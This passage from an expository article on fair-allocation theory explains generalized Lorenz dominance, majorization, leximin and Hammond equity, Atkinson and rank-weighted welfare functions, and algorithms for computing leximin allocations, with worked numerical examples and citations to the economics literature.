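φ(x₁) + ... + φ(x_n) ≥ φ(y₁) + ... + φ(y_n) for every non-decreasing concave φ.

To prove this from left to right, suppose that every prefix sum of x is at least as large as y's, and let g be the difference between the totals. Giving g to the richest person in y changes only the last prefix sum and makes the totals equal, so progressive transfers lead from the new vector to x. The gift cannot lower the sum of the φ values because φ is non-decreasing, and the transfers cannot lower it because φ is concave. For instance, (1, 3, 8) becomes (1, 3, 9) when the richest person receives 1 unit, and then (3, 4, 6) when that person gives 2 units to the poorest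 and 1 to the middle person.

The converse follows from the argument in the previous section, which recovered the prefix sums from the capped functions min(a, t). The argument still works because these functions are non-decreasing as well as concave. It used the function φ(a) = −a only to force the totals to be equal, and the new condition excludes this function because it is decreasing.

The observer in the previous section expects to occupy each position with equal probability, so to that observer x is a lottery over amounts. Generalized Lorenz dominance is then second-order stochastic dominance, a standard way of comparing lotteries. One lottery dominates another if its average shortfall below z is no larger, for every level z. For x the average shortfall is z − M_z(x)/n, where M_z(x) is the capped sum from the same section. Le Breton (1991), in *Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics*,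 gives the shortfall and Lorenz forms of this condition side by side. The average shortfall is the area under the cumulative distribution function up to z, and the generalized Lorenz curve is the area under that function's inverse.

### What the economists proved

Economists reached this theorem through a narrower problem. *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies* (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990) describes Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper as dealing with the redistribution of a fixed total of income. Atkinson assumed that welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, and that everyone has the same increasing, strictly concave utility function. He showed that one distribution has a higher Lorenz curve than another exactly when every such function gives it higher welfare. Until then, economists had mostly used the Lorenz curve to describe inequality, not to judge welfare.

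The assumption that utility is increasing matters only when the totals differ. When the totals are equal, adding a multiple of a to φ(a) raises both sums equally, so it cannot change which is larger, and a large enough multiple makes the function increasing over the relevant range.

Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969. Atkinson learned of that paper only after a journal had accepted his own, according to a tribute by Aaberge et al. (2017). Trannoy and Weymark also credit Kolm with a version of the general theorem, which covers unequal totals.

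In 1973 Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett removed the assumption that welfare is a sum. Trannoy and Weymark note that the 1973 argument extends easily to generalized Lorenz curves, where it covers every welfare function that is increasing, symmetric and quasi-concave. A function is quasi-concave if a mixture of two equally good distributions is always at least as good as either. The product of everyone's amounts is quasi-concave for positive amounts, although it is not concave.

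Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett also compared populations of different sizes, using Dalton's principle that copying a whole population leaves inequality unchanged. For example, three copies of a two-person group can be compared with two copies of a three-person group, since both have six members. This method commits the planner to judging welfare per person. Trannoy and Weymark object that a poor country then counts as worse off if its average utility falls very slightly while its population grows a great deal, and develop an alternative in which adding people can count as an improvement. The problem does not arise when every allocation involves the same n people.

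Anthony Shorrocks introduced the name "generalized Lorenz" in 1983 and used the curves to compare countries. Economists usually credit the theorem for unequal totals to him, or to him and Nanak Kakwani jointly. According to Trannoy and Weymark, Shorrocks did not state the theorem explicitly, but it follows from one of his corollaries and some accompanying remarks. Kakwani stated it in 1984. The mathematician Miodrag Tomić had already proved it for populations of equal size in 1949.

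### Incomes and welfare

If the vectors list incomes, the theorem supports conclusions about the sum of utilities only if everyone gets the same utility from the same income. Le Breton calls this assumption "very demanding". When people get different utility from the same amount of a resource, as in the earlier example of two people sharing food, the planner has to list utilities instead of amounts.

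Even with identical people, a more equal distribution of income can make the distribution of utility less fair if it changes prices. Foster and colleagues construct a market with two goods and three traders who have the same concave utility function. Each of the two poorer traders starts with one twelfth of total income, and the rich trader then gives some of both goods to each of them. The recipients want to spend their extra income on the first good, so its price relative to the second rises from 1 to 7/6. One recipient buys only that good, and ends up with less of it despite having more income. The traders' utilities go from (600, 600, 610) to about (593, 601, 608). The prefix sums fall from 600, 1,200 and 1,810 to about 593, 1,194 and 1,802, so the utility vector before the gift generalized-Lorenz-dominates the one after it.

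The example is consistent with the theorem, which applies to final vectors and doesn't cover how people respond to a policy. It does mean that a planner should compare the allocations after people have traded, not the initial gifts.

### How often the generalized order gives an answer

Some empirical studies have found that ordinary Lorenz curves rank only a small minority of pairs of real income distributions, because many of the curves cross. By contrast, Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* reports that generalized curves ranked about 82–84% of the pairs when John Bishop, John Formby and Paul Thistle applied them to two international data sets. Some prominent cases still could not be ranked. Japan's distribution, for example, dominated 16 others but could not be ranked against 9.

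Most of that success has little to do with equality. Bishop, Formby and Thistle also tried rank dominance, which requires x(k) ≥ y(k) for every k. The poorest person in x must have at least as much as the poorest in y, and likewise for the second poorest and everyone above them. A planner can accept this ranking without any view about inequality, and it alone ranked 75–78% of the pairs. They concluded that much of the generalized order's power "derives from efficiency preference rather than equity preference".

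Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993) later compared ten Western countries in *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty* and found a larger role for generalized Lorenz dominance. Rank dominance settled just over half of the pairs, and generalized Lorenz dominance settled another quarter. To allow for sampling error, they counted only statistically reliable differences.

Moore argues that the generalized Lorenz order gives very little weight to equality, because it never conflicts with a ranking that compares average incomes first and uses the Gini coefficient only to break ties. That is correct, but a similar argument works in the other direction. If x generalized-Lorenz-dominates y, the worst-off person in x has at least as much as the worst-off person in y, so the order never conflicts with a strict difference in the minimum. It therefore ranks one allocation above another only when people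 who care mainly about the total and people who care mainly about the poorest can both accept the ranking.

Combining expert opinions is not an easy way to rank the remaining pairs of distributions. Suppose that several experts each have a complete and continuous ranking of distributions by inequality that strictly respects majorization. They agree on every pair that majorization ranks, but may disagree on other pairs. Le Breton and Trannoy proved in 1987 that no rule can merge their rankings into another of the same kind while meeting three conditions like Arrow's. The merged ranking of any two distributions must depend only on how the experts rank those two, it must follow the experts when they all strictly agree, and no single expert's strict preferences may always prevail.

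### When less is better

For burdens such as costs or delays, x is at least as fair as y if S_k(x) ≤ S_k(y) for every k, where S_k is the sum of the k largest entries. This relation is called weak submajorization, and x is said to be weakly submajorized by y. For goods, the condition is P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k, and x is said to be weakly supermajorized by y.

When the totals are equal, the two versions give the same ranking. The k largest entries and the n − k smallest add up to the total, so S_k falls exactly when P_(n−k) rises. When the totals differ, the versions come apart, and neither is simply the reverse of the other:

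| Pair | Fairer if the entries are goods | Fairer if the entries are burdens |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 2) and (1, 4) | Neither | (2, 2) |
| (2, 2) and (0, 3) | (2, 2) | Neither |
| (1, 1) and (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |

In the second row, (1, 4) has one more unit in total. If the units are goods, the larger total is an advantage that has to be weighed against the greater inequality. If they are burdens, (1, 4) is worse in both respects. In the third row, (0, 3) has the smaller total, which is a drawback for goods but an advantage for burdens.

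Negating every entry turns one version into the other, because the k largest burdens become the k smallest entries. The theorem therefore carries over, with non-decreasing convex cost functions replacing non-decreasing concave welfare functions. The capped sums become sums of the amounts by which burdens exceed a threshold t. For a set of machines, this might be the total load above the level each can safely carry.

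The burdens version can also be applied to incomes, and Mosler uses it to compare distributions before and after a tax that shrinks the total. But it measures disparity, not welfare. If the richest person in (1, 3, 8) loses 1 unit and nobody receives it, the sums of the one, two and three largest entries fall from 8, 11 and 12 to 7, 10 and 11, which this version counts as an improvement. The generalized Lorenz order counts the same change as a loss.

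### Names for the same comparisons

"Lorenz dominance" has different meanings in different fields. In economics, the unqualified term usually refers to shares. In work on claims problems, such as dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors, every division pays out the same total, so comparing shares gives the same result as comparing amounts. Bosmans and Lauwers (2007), in *Lorenz comparisons of nine rules for the adjudication of conflicting claims*, consider claims of 500, 2,000 and 3,500 when only 1,500 is available. Equal awards of 500 each Lorenz-dominate the proportional division of 125, 500 and 875.

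In fair division, which often concerns indivisible items and people who want different things, an allocation is called "Lorenz dominating" if it generalized-Lorenz-dominates every other feasible allocation. The totals can differ because an item may be worth something to one person and nothing to another. Suppose A values each of three items at 1, while B values only the first, also at 1. Giving B the first item and A the other two produces utilities of (2, 1), with prefix sums of 1 and 3. No allocation can give the worse-off person more than 1 or both people together more than 3, so this allocation is Lorenz dominating. If we compared shares instead, throwing away one of A's items would rank higher, because (1, 1) is more equal.

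| Condition for x to be at least as fair as y | Economics | Mathematics | Fair division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals, and P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k | Lorenz dominance with equal means | x is majorized by y | Lorenz dominance, in claims problems |
| P_k(x)/P_n(x) ≥ P_k(y)/P_n(y) for every k | Relative Lorenz dominance, or just Lorenz dominance | Majorization of shares | No common name |
| P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k, with any totals | Generalized or weak Lorenz dominance; second-order stochastic dominance | x is weakly supermajorized by y | Lorenz dominance; "Lorenz dominating" if it holds against every feasible y |
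| The first condition, after subtracting the mean from every entry | Absolute Lorenz dominance | Majorization of deviations from the mean | No common name |
| S_k(x) ≤ S_k(y) for every k, for burdens | No common name | x is weakly submajorized by y | No common name |

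## What does leximin demand?

Leximin first compares what the worst-off person has in each allocation. If those amounts are equal, it compares the second worst-off, and so on up the sorted vectors until two amounts differ. So x beats y if there is a position k with x(k) > y(k) and x(i) = y(i) for every i < k. For example, (1, 1, 4) beats (0.9, 3, 3) at the first position, and (1, 2, 2) beats (1, 1, 4) at the second. Two allocations tie only if their sorted vectors are identical, so leximin is a complete order.

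Max-min compares only the smallest amounts, so a wasteful allocation can be optimal under it. Suppose the farmers' second well yields only half a unit, so B cannot get more than 0.5. No allocation then raises the minimum above 0.5, so (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is max-min optimal even though it leaves 1 unit in the first well. The leximin allocation is (1, 0.5, 1), which uses all the water. Unlike max-min, leximin satisfies the strong Pareto principle.

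### From Rawls to leximin

The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* summarizes his difference principle as requiring social and economic inequalities to improve, and ideally maximize, the life situation of the least advantaged group. Rawls imagined people negotiating the structure of society in an "original position", before they know their own place in it. In Chen and Hooker's account of the argument, people can rationally accept the risk of ending up at the bottom only if the worst-off person would have been worse off in any other society.

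Rawls applied the principle only to the design of social institutions, and only to "primary goods", meaning goods any rational person would want. Applying it to utilities or litres of water goes beyond his argument.

The lexical version of maximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on, appeared in Amartya Sen's work in 1970 and in Rawls's book in 1971. Sen (1976), in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, shortened its name to "leximin".

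### Hammond equity

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond derived leximin from an axiom about conflicts between two people. Suppose that x and y differ only in what persons i and j receive, and that

y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j.

Hammond equity says that x is at least as good as y if moving from y to x changes only two people's allocations, the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses, and their ranking stays the same. The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer the recipient gets everything the giver loses, but Hammond equity applies even if almost all of it is lost. For the farmers, it makes (0.1, 1, 0.05) at least as good as (3, 1, 0), although the move takes 2.9 units from A and gives C only 0.05.

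Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, state Hammond's theorem as follows: leximin is the only criterion that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. To see how the axioms combine, start from (0.9, 3, 3) and take two steps that Hammond equity approves:

(0.9, 3, 3) → (0.93, 0.99, 3) → (0.95, 0.99, 0.99).

In each step the worst-off person gains a little and one other person drops to just below 1. Everyone has more in (1, 1, 4) than in the last vector, so (1, 1, 4) is strictly better than that vector and therefore than (0.9, 3, 3).

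The general proof works the same way. By anonymity, we can put both vectors in increasing order. Let k be the first position where they differ, with x(k) > y(k). We raise y(k) in small steps that keep it below x(k), and in each step lower one richer person who has x(k) or more to a level between the new y(k) and x(k). Once everyone from position k upwards has less than x(k), x is better by strong Pareto. Weak Pareto would not be enough, because the first k − 1 people have the same amounts in both vectors.

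According to *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, Hammond equity ranks one distribution as less unequal than another when two criteria agree. One is leximin, and the other starts from the best-off person and prefers that person to have less. Hammond equity does not by itself favour higher amounts, and adding the condition that more is better leaves only leximin.

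### Deriving leximin from what a planner can compare

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reached leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They considered rules that take everyone's utility function and rank a set of at least three alternatives. Leximin is the only such rule that satisfies six axioms:

- **Independence.** The ranking of two alternatives depends only on people's utilities in those two.
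- **Strong Pareto.**
- **Anonymity.**
- **Co-ordinality.** Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities does not change the ranking, so only comparisons of levels matter.
- **Separability.** People who are indifferent between all the alternatives do not affect the ranking, however well or badly off they are.
- **Minimal equity.** The rule is not leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which gives priority to the best-off.

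Suppose only two people, i and j, disagree about x and y, with utilities in the order y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j. By separability, we can ignore everyone else. An increasing function can turn any four numbers in this order into any other four, so by co-ordinality the rule must rank x and y the same way in all such conflicts. They cannot all be ties, because if (1, 2) and (0.5, 2) both tied with (0, 3), they would also tie with each other, but (1, 2) is better by strong Pareto. So the rule must always favour either the worse-off person, which leads to leximin, or the better-off person, which leads to leximax. Minimal equity rules out leximax.

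The same paper derives utilitarianism by changing what the planner can compare. It replaces co-ordinality with the requirement that the ranking stay the same when the zero of each person's utility scale shifts separately, or when the unit of every scale changes by the same factor. The planner can then compare people's gains and losses but not their utility levels.

| Axioms | The only rule that satisfies them |
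|---|---|
| Anonymity, strong Pareto, Hammond equity | Leximin |
| Independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, co-ordinality, separability, minimal equity | Leximin |
| Independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, comparable gains without comparable levels | Sum of utilities |
| Anonymity, weak Pareto, Hammond equity, continuity | Max-min |

The result in the last row is due to Bosmans and Ooghe. Continuity means that if x is at least as good as every vector in a convergent sequence, it is also at least as good as the limit, and if every vector in the sequence is at least as good as x, so is the limit.

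A planner who can compare both levels and gains has more options, but d'Aspremont and Gevers left open which other rules are possible. Sakamoto (2020) reports later work showing that the only rules satisfying strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity are leximin and "weak utilitarian" rules, which follow the sum of utilities whenever the sums differ. Intermediate rules become possible if the planner gives up separability and lets the welfare of unaffected people influence the choice.

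### Tiny gains and huge losses

The main objection to both max-min and leximin is that they let the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweigh any losses to everyone else. Chen and Hooker illustrate this with a budget for treating patients, one of whom has an incurable disease. Suppose ten patients share 100 units of treatment. Nine get 1 unit of utility from each unit of treatment, but the tenth gets only 0.01. Both rules give every patient about 0.92 units of utility, and the tenth patient uses about 92 units of treatment. Without that patient, the others could each have had about 11 units of utility.

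The loss leximin requires depends on the feasible set. If only the first 10 units of treatment can help the tenth patient, leximin gives 10 units to each of the others too. Max-min would also allow giving each of the others only 0.1 units, which leaves most of the budget unspent.

Sen finds priority for the worse-off reasonable in a community of two, at least if nobody can measure gains and losses, but doubts that it makes sense in a community of a billion. The step from two people to many is hard to avoid, because small conflicts can be chained together:

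(1, 10, 10, 10) → (1.1, 2, 10, 10) → (1.2, 2, 2, 10) → (1.3, 2, 2, 2).

Each step changes only two people's amounts and is acceptable under Hammond equity. Overall, one person gains 0.3 and three people lose 8 each. Sen traces the problem to separability, a seemingly harmless condition that lets the planner judge each step without considering the others. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that if individual welfare functions are unrestricted and the choice between two options is independent of other options, a rule that is equitable in every two-person conflict must be equitable, in the same sense, for the whole society.

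Egalitarians have a different reason to object to Hammond equity. Bosmans and Ooghe compare (10, 100, 1,000, 1,000) with (11, 11, 1,000, 1,000). Hammond equity favours the second, although the Gini coefficient rises from about 0.46 to 0.49 because the second-poorest person falls even further behind the two richest. They therefore propose a weaker axiom that applies only when one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off, so that narrowing the gap clearly reduces inequality. Together with anonymity, continuity and weak Pareto, this weaker axiom still implies max-min.

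Defenders of leximin reply that "tiny" and "huge" may have no meaning. Hammond argued in 1991 that his axiom is demanding only if differences in utility can be compared between people. Sen agrees that the objection fails if only levels are comparable, but says it needs an answer if differences are comparable too. The reply is good for felt happiness but not for litres of water or money, where A's loss of 2.9 units can be compared directly with C's gain of 0.05. A planner who relies on this reply also has to give up Lorenz comparisons, because prefix sums are meaningless without comparable differences.

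Another reply is that leximin can be a useful criticism of utilitarianism without being a complete theory, since utilitarianism can favour the better-off person even when only two people are involved. Sen notes that Rawls was modest about his own theory, calling it "not a fully satisfactory theory" but an alternative to the utilitarian view.

### Why no single number can represent leximin

If amounts can vary continuously, then even for two people there is no real-valued function W that is higher for x than for y exactly when leximin ranks x higher. Suppose there were. For each a between 0 and 1, leximin ranks (a, 2) above (a, 1), so W(a, 2) would be greater than W(a, 1), with a gap between them. If b is larger than a, leximin ranks (b, 1) above (a, 2), so the gap for b would lie entirely above the gap for a. Every gap contains a rational number, and the gaps would not overlap, so each value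 of a would have a different rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of a and only countably many rational numbers.

Leximin is also discontinuous. It ranks (1 + 1/m, 1 + 1/m) above (1, 2) for every positive whole number m, but ranks the limit (1, 1) below (1, 2). A tiny error in measuring the worst-off person's amount can therefore reverse the ranking. Max-min avoids such jumps by treating (1, 1) and (1, 2) as equally good.

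### The Atkinson family

Welfare functions can still come arbitrarily close to leximin. For positive amounts and an inequality aversion r ≥ 0, the Atkinson family is

W_r(x) = [x₁^(1−r) + ... + x_n^(1−r)]/(1 − r),

with ln x₁ + ... + ln x_n in the case r = 1. Setting r = 0 gives the sum, and r = 1 ranks allocations by Nash welfare. A small gain for one person is worth 2^r times as much as an equal gain for someone who has twice as much. That factor is 2 when r = 1 and 128 when r = 7. Chen and Hooker point out that it is rarely obvious which value suits a given application.

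The standard formula [(x₁^(1−r) + ... + x_n^(1−r))/n]^(1/(1−r)) gives the same ranking. Its value is the amount that would produce the same welfare if everyone had it. As r grows, this amount approaches the smallest xᵢ.

When r is above 1, the divisor 1 − r is negative, so a smaller sum of powers means higher welfare:

| r | Sum of x_i^(1−r) for (1, 1, 4) | Sum for (0.9, 3, 3) | Higher welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
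| 7 | 2.000 | 1.884 | (0.9, 3, 3) |
| 8 | 2.000 | 2.092 | (1, 1, 4) |

The ranking switches to leximin's at about r = 7.6, and a similar switch happens for every pair. Suppose that x beats y at position k. The earlier entries are equal and cancel out. The remaining n − k + 1 entries of x contribute at most (n − k + 1)x(k)^(1−r), while those of y contribute at least y(k)^(1−r). So W_r ranks x higher whenever

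r > 1 + ln(n − k + 1)/ln(x(k)/y(k)).

The closer x(k) and y(k) are, the larger r may have to be. If we replace 0.9 by 0.99 in the example, the switch comes only at about r = 70. No single r works for every pair, because for any r, a large gain to someone else outweighs a small enough loss to the worst-off person under W_r.

Chen and Hooker's formulas show how much one person can lose for another's gain at each value of r. If two people have s each and r is above 1, lowering one of them to 2^(−1/(r−1)) × s or less reduces welfare, however much the other gains. For s = 1, this threshold is 0.5 when r = 2, about 0.89 when r = 7 and about 0.91 when r = 8. It approaches 1 as r grows but never reaches it. When r is 1 or less, a large enough gain to one person can outweigh any loss that leaves the other with a positive amount.

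If there are only finitely many possible vectors, a single r can reproduce leximin exactly. Suppose three people each receive a whole number of units from 1 to 10. The larger of any two different amounts is then at least 10/9 times the smaller, so r = 12 is enough by the bound above.

### Ordered weighted averages

Another route to leximin attaches weights to ranks. An ordered weighted average, or generalized Gini welfare function, has the form

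w₁x(1) + w₂x(2) + ... + w_n x(n), with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ ... ≥ w_n ≥ 0 and w₁ > 0.

Equal weights give the sum, up to a constant factor, and putting all the weight on w₁ gives max-min. The weighted sum equals (w₁ − w₂)P₁ + (w₂ − w₃)P₂ + ... + w_n P_n. This is a combination of prefix sums with non-negative coefficients, so the weighted sum is canonical.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, derive rank-weighted sums from anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and one further axiom. When two vectors are both in increasing order, their ranking must not change if we multiply both by the same positive number, or add to both a third vector that is also in increasing order. Adding the Pigou–Dalton principle ensures that the weights never increase with rank. These functions also have uses in computing. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal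 Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use strictly decreasing weights to train software whose decisions affect several users.

Welfare with weights 1, ε, ε² and so on approaches leximin as ε shrinks. With these weights, the welfare of (1, 1, 4) minus that of (0.9, 3, 3) is 0.1 − 2ε + ε², which is positive for ε = 0.05 but negative for ε = 0.06. As with r, no single ε works for every pair, since halving the gap between the two minimums roughly halves the largest ε that gives leximin's ranking.

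A fixed ε is enough if amounts are bounded and any two different amounts differ by at least some minimum step. For example, if amounts are whole numbers from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 turn a sorted vector into a three-digit number. Then (1, 2, 2) becomes 122 and (1, 1, 4) becomes 114, and comparing these numbers is the same as applying leximin. With 50 people, the largest weight would be 10⁴⁹ times the smallest. Chen and Hooker reject a single-model method for leximin because the coefficients it needs are too large for most practical purposes.

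### Computing a leximin allocation

The standard algorithm avoids large weights by solving a series of smaller problems. For a convex feasible set that is closed and bounded, it repeats these steps until it has fixed everyone's amount:

1. Find the largest z such that everyone whose amount is not yet fixed can have at least z, while the others keep their fixed amounts.
2. For each person whose amount is not yet fixed, find the most that person can have if these conditions still hold for everyone else.
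3. Fix the amount at z for anyone who cannot get more than z.

In the version of the farmers' problem where B's well yields half a unit, the first round gives z = 0.5. A and C can each have more, but B cannot, so the algorithm fixes B's amount at 0.5. The second round gives z = 1. Neither A nor C can exceed 1 unless the other falls below it, so the algorithm stops at (1, 0.5, 1).

Convexity guarantees that each round fixes at least one person's amount. If each person whose amount isn't yet fixed could get more than z in some allocation that gives the others not yet fixed at least z, the average of those allocations would give them all more than z, so z would not be the largest possible value. Without convexity, the algorithm can get stuck. If only (1, 2) and (2, 1) are feasible, then z = 1, but each person can have 2 while the other has 1, so the round fixes nobody's amount.

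Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Tomasz Śliwiński developed an alternative based on prefix sums. It maximizes P₁, then maximizes P₂ while keeping P₁ at its maximum, and continues up to P_n. With the earlier sums fixed, maximizing P_k is the same as maximizing x(k), so the result is leximin-optimal. The later maximums can be lower than the best prefix sums P*_k, because the allocation must also keep the earlier sums fixed.

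### When the solver is inexact

Computers often cannot solve even the first step, finding the best minimum, exactly. It is NP-hard for some simple problems with indivisible items, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) show in *Leximin Approximation* that small errors can also break the standard algorithm. Suppose two people share 1 unit and the solver finds a minimum of 0.49 instead of 0.5. Either person can then have 0.51 while the other has 0.49, so the algorithm fixes neither amount and may never stop.

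"Approximately leximin" has no obvious definition. If the leximin optimum is (1, 2, 3), we might accept any vector with at least 90% of each entry, such as (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). But (0.9, 1000, 1000) may also be feasible, and it has the same minimum and is far better in the other entries. Requiring the later entries to be close to 1000 would exclude (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), but it would also exclude the optimum (1, 2, 3).

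Hartman and colleagues solve this by letting one vector rule out another only if it offers a substantial improvement. For an accuracy c between 0 and 1, y rules out x if some entry y(k) is greater than x(k)/c and every earlier entry of y is at least as large as the matching entry of x. An allocation is approximately optimal if no feasible allocation rules it out. With c = 0.9, (0.9, 1000, 1000) rules out (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) but not (1, 2, 3).

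They then prove that the prefix-sum method still works with an inexact solver. If each step achieves at least a fraction c of its best possible value, the final allocation is approximately optimal with accuracy c²/(1 − c + c²), however many people there are. This is about 0.89 for c = 0.9, and one third for c = 0.5.

### From total utility to leximin

Even a solver with that accuracy can be hard to build for the later steps. In *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025) show that lotteries need only an easier kind of solver, one that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. All utilities must be non-negative, and one possible outcome must give everyone zero. The method runs the solver with different weights and combines a manageable number of the resulting outcomes into a lottery.

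In the kidney exchange example, a weighted sum shows how high the worst-off pair's chance of a transplant can be. A lottery that picks the three-way ring with probability p, and the two-way swap otherwise, gives the four pairs chances (1 − p, 1, p, p). With weight 1/2 on each of pairs 1 and 3, the weighted sum is 1/2 for either outcome, so no lottery can give both pairs more than 1/2. Setting p = 1/2 reaches that bound. By the minimax theorem, some choice of weights always gives a matching bound, so a planner can find the best minimum by searching over weights. Maximizing the unweighted sum would always select the ring, which helps three pairs but leaves pair 1 with nothing.

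The 2025 method preserves the solver's accuracy. If the solver always achieves at least a fraction c of the best weighted sum, leximin ranks the resulting expected utilities at least as high as c times those of any other lottery. But this guarantee can be weak for people other than the worst-off. If the best possible vector is (1, 2, 3) and c = 0.9, then (0.91, 0.91, 0.91) meets the guarantee because its minimum exceeds 0.9. It would fail under the 2023 definition, since (1, 2, 3) gives the second worst-off person more than twice as much.

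For indivisible items whose values add up, giving each item to the person with the highest weighted value maximizes the weighted sum. The reduction therefore finds an exactly leximin-optimal lottery in polynomial time, even though finding a single allocation that maximizes the minimum utility is NP-hard. When utilities are submodular, meaning that extra items have diminishing value, the reduction achieves an accuracy of 1/2 with certainty, or 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) with high probability, and doing better than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard.

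Part of the gain comes from measuring something different, because the lottery is leximin-optimal in expected utility rather than in what people receive after the draw.

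## How are the three orders related?

If one allocation generalized-Lorenz-dominates another, leximin ranks it at least as high. The converse fails because leximin ranks every pair of allocations, including pairs whose prefix sums cross. Majorization is generalized Lorenz dominance between vectors with equal totals, so it implies leximin preference too.

### From Pareto dominance to leximin

One vector Pareto-dominates another if nobody has less in it and someone has more. For allocations to the same n people,

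Pareto dominance ⇒ generalized Lorenz dominance ⇒ leximin preference.

To prove the first implication, suppose that nobody has less in x than in y. The k worst-off people in x hold P_k(x) in total. The same people hold at most P_k(x) in y, and P_k(y) is the smallest total that any k people hold in y. So P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y).

For the second implication, suppose that P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k and that the sorted vectors differ. Let k be the first place where they differ. The k − 1 worst-off people hold the same total in both vectors, so

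P_k(x) − P_k(y) = x(k) − y(k).

The left side is nonnegative and the right side is nonzero, so x(k) > y(k), and leximin ranks x higher. If the sorted vectors are equal, x and y are tied in both orders.

Relative Lorenz dominance has no place in this chain, because it can violate the Pareto principle.

When the totals are equal, the argument also works from the top. Let k be the last place where the sorted vectors differ. Everyone above that place has the same amount in both, so P_k(x) = P_k(y). Since P_(k−1)(x) ≥ P_(k−1)(y), the k-th person must have less in x. Majorization therefore also implies preference under the rule that compares vectors from the best-off person down and favours the one with less at the first difference. *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* calls this rule antileximax. It is leximin's mirror image for burdens, and many authors call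 it leximax. The leximax of the previous section also starts with the best-off person, but favours the vector in which that person has more. Frank and Murota (2018), in *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II*, prove both implications for vectors of whole numbers.

The chain implies that a leximin-optimal allocation is always Lorenz-undominated, because leximin would rank any feasible allocation that strictly Lorenz-dominated it above it. But it need not be Lorenz-dominant: in the farmers' original problem, leximin selects (1, 1, 1), which does not Lorenz-dominate (3, 1, 0).

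But if a Lorenz-dominant allocation y exists, every leximin-optimal allocation x is also Lorenz-dominant. Leximin ranks y at least as high as x because y dominates x, and x at least as high as y because x is optimal. The two therefore have the same sorted vector. So we can look for a Lorenz-dominant allocation by computing a leximin optimum and checking whether each of its prefix sums equals the best prefix sum P*_k.

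### When leximin ranks a pair and Lorenz dominance does not

Suppose that three people can share 6 units as (1, 1, 4) or as (0, 3, 3).

| Allocation | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | Smallest amount | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 4) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Neither (1, 1, 4) nor (0, 3, 3) Lorenz-dominates the other, because their prefix sums cross. Leximin ranks (1, 1, 4) higher because the worst-off person has 1 unit instead of 0. Antileximax ranks (0, 3, 3) higher because the best-off person has 3 units instead of 4. The totals are equal, so the two orders are not disagreeing about equality versus efficiency. To get from (0, 3, 3) to (1, 1, 4), one of the people with 3 units gives 1 to the poorest person and 1 to the other person with 3. The first transfer reduces inequality and the second increases it.

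With three people and equal totals, x is majorized by y whenever leximin and antileximax both rank x at least as high as y. The leximin ranking implies that the smallest amount, P₁, is at least as large in x. The antileximax ranking implies that the largest amount is no larger in x, so P₂, the total minus the largest amount, is at least as large too. This fails with four people. Frank and Murota's counterexample, with 3 added to every entry to avoid negative amounts, compares (1, 1, 5, 5) with (0, 3, 3, 6). The first has the larger minimum and the smaller maximum, so both orders rank it higher. But its prefix sums are 1, 2, 7 and 12, against 0, 3, 6 and 12, so the poorest two people together have less and the first is not majorized by the second.

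Frank and Murota also describe the orders by the functions that define them. They work with burdens, but the same idea applies to goods. As the theorem for unequal totals showed, generalized Lorenz dominance compares the sums of φ over all people for every non-decreasing concave φ. If amounts are whole numbers, leximin needs only one such function, φ(a) = −n^(−a). Taking one unit from a person multiplies that person's term by n, and this loss is larger than anything better-off people could gain in total. For our three people, the sum is about −0.68 for (1, 1, 4) and −1.07 for (0, 3, 3), so leximin ranks (1, 1, 4) higher.

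This function is increasing and concave, so it must rank x higher if x Lorenz-dominates y. For whole numbers, this gives a second proof that Lorenz dominance implies leximin preference. Leximin is the only complete order of the three because a single function can rank any two vectors, whereas the functions in a large class may rank them differently.

### Lossless transfers and leaky ones

Generalized Lorenz dominance and leximin both satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto, but they differ in which transfers qualify as improvements. Generalized Lorenz dominance requires the recipient to get everything the giver loses.

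Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, compare (12, 9) with (11, 11) to show how transfers combine with the Pareto principle. Moving 1 unit from the first person to the second turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and giving the second person 1 more unit produces (11, 11). Such a sequence of transfers and increases exists whenever one vector generalized-Lorenz-dominates another, as the proof for unequal totals showed. Ogryczak's "fair dominance", which he defined by reorderings, progressive transfers and increases, is therefore the same relation as generalized Lorenz dominance.

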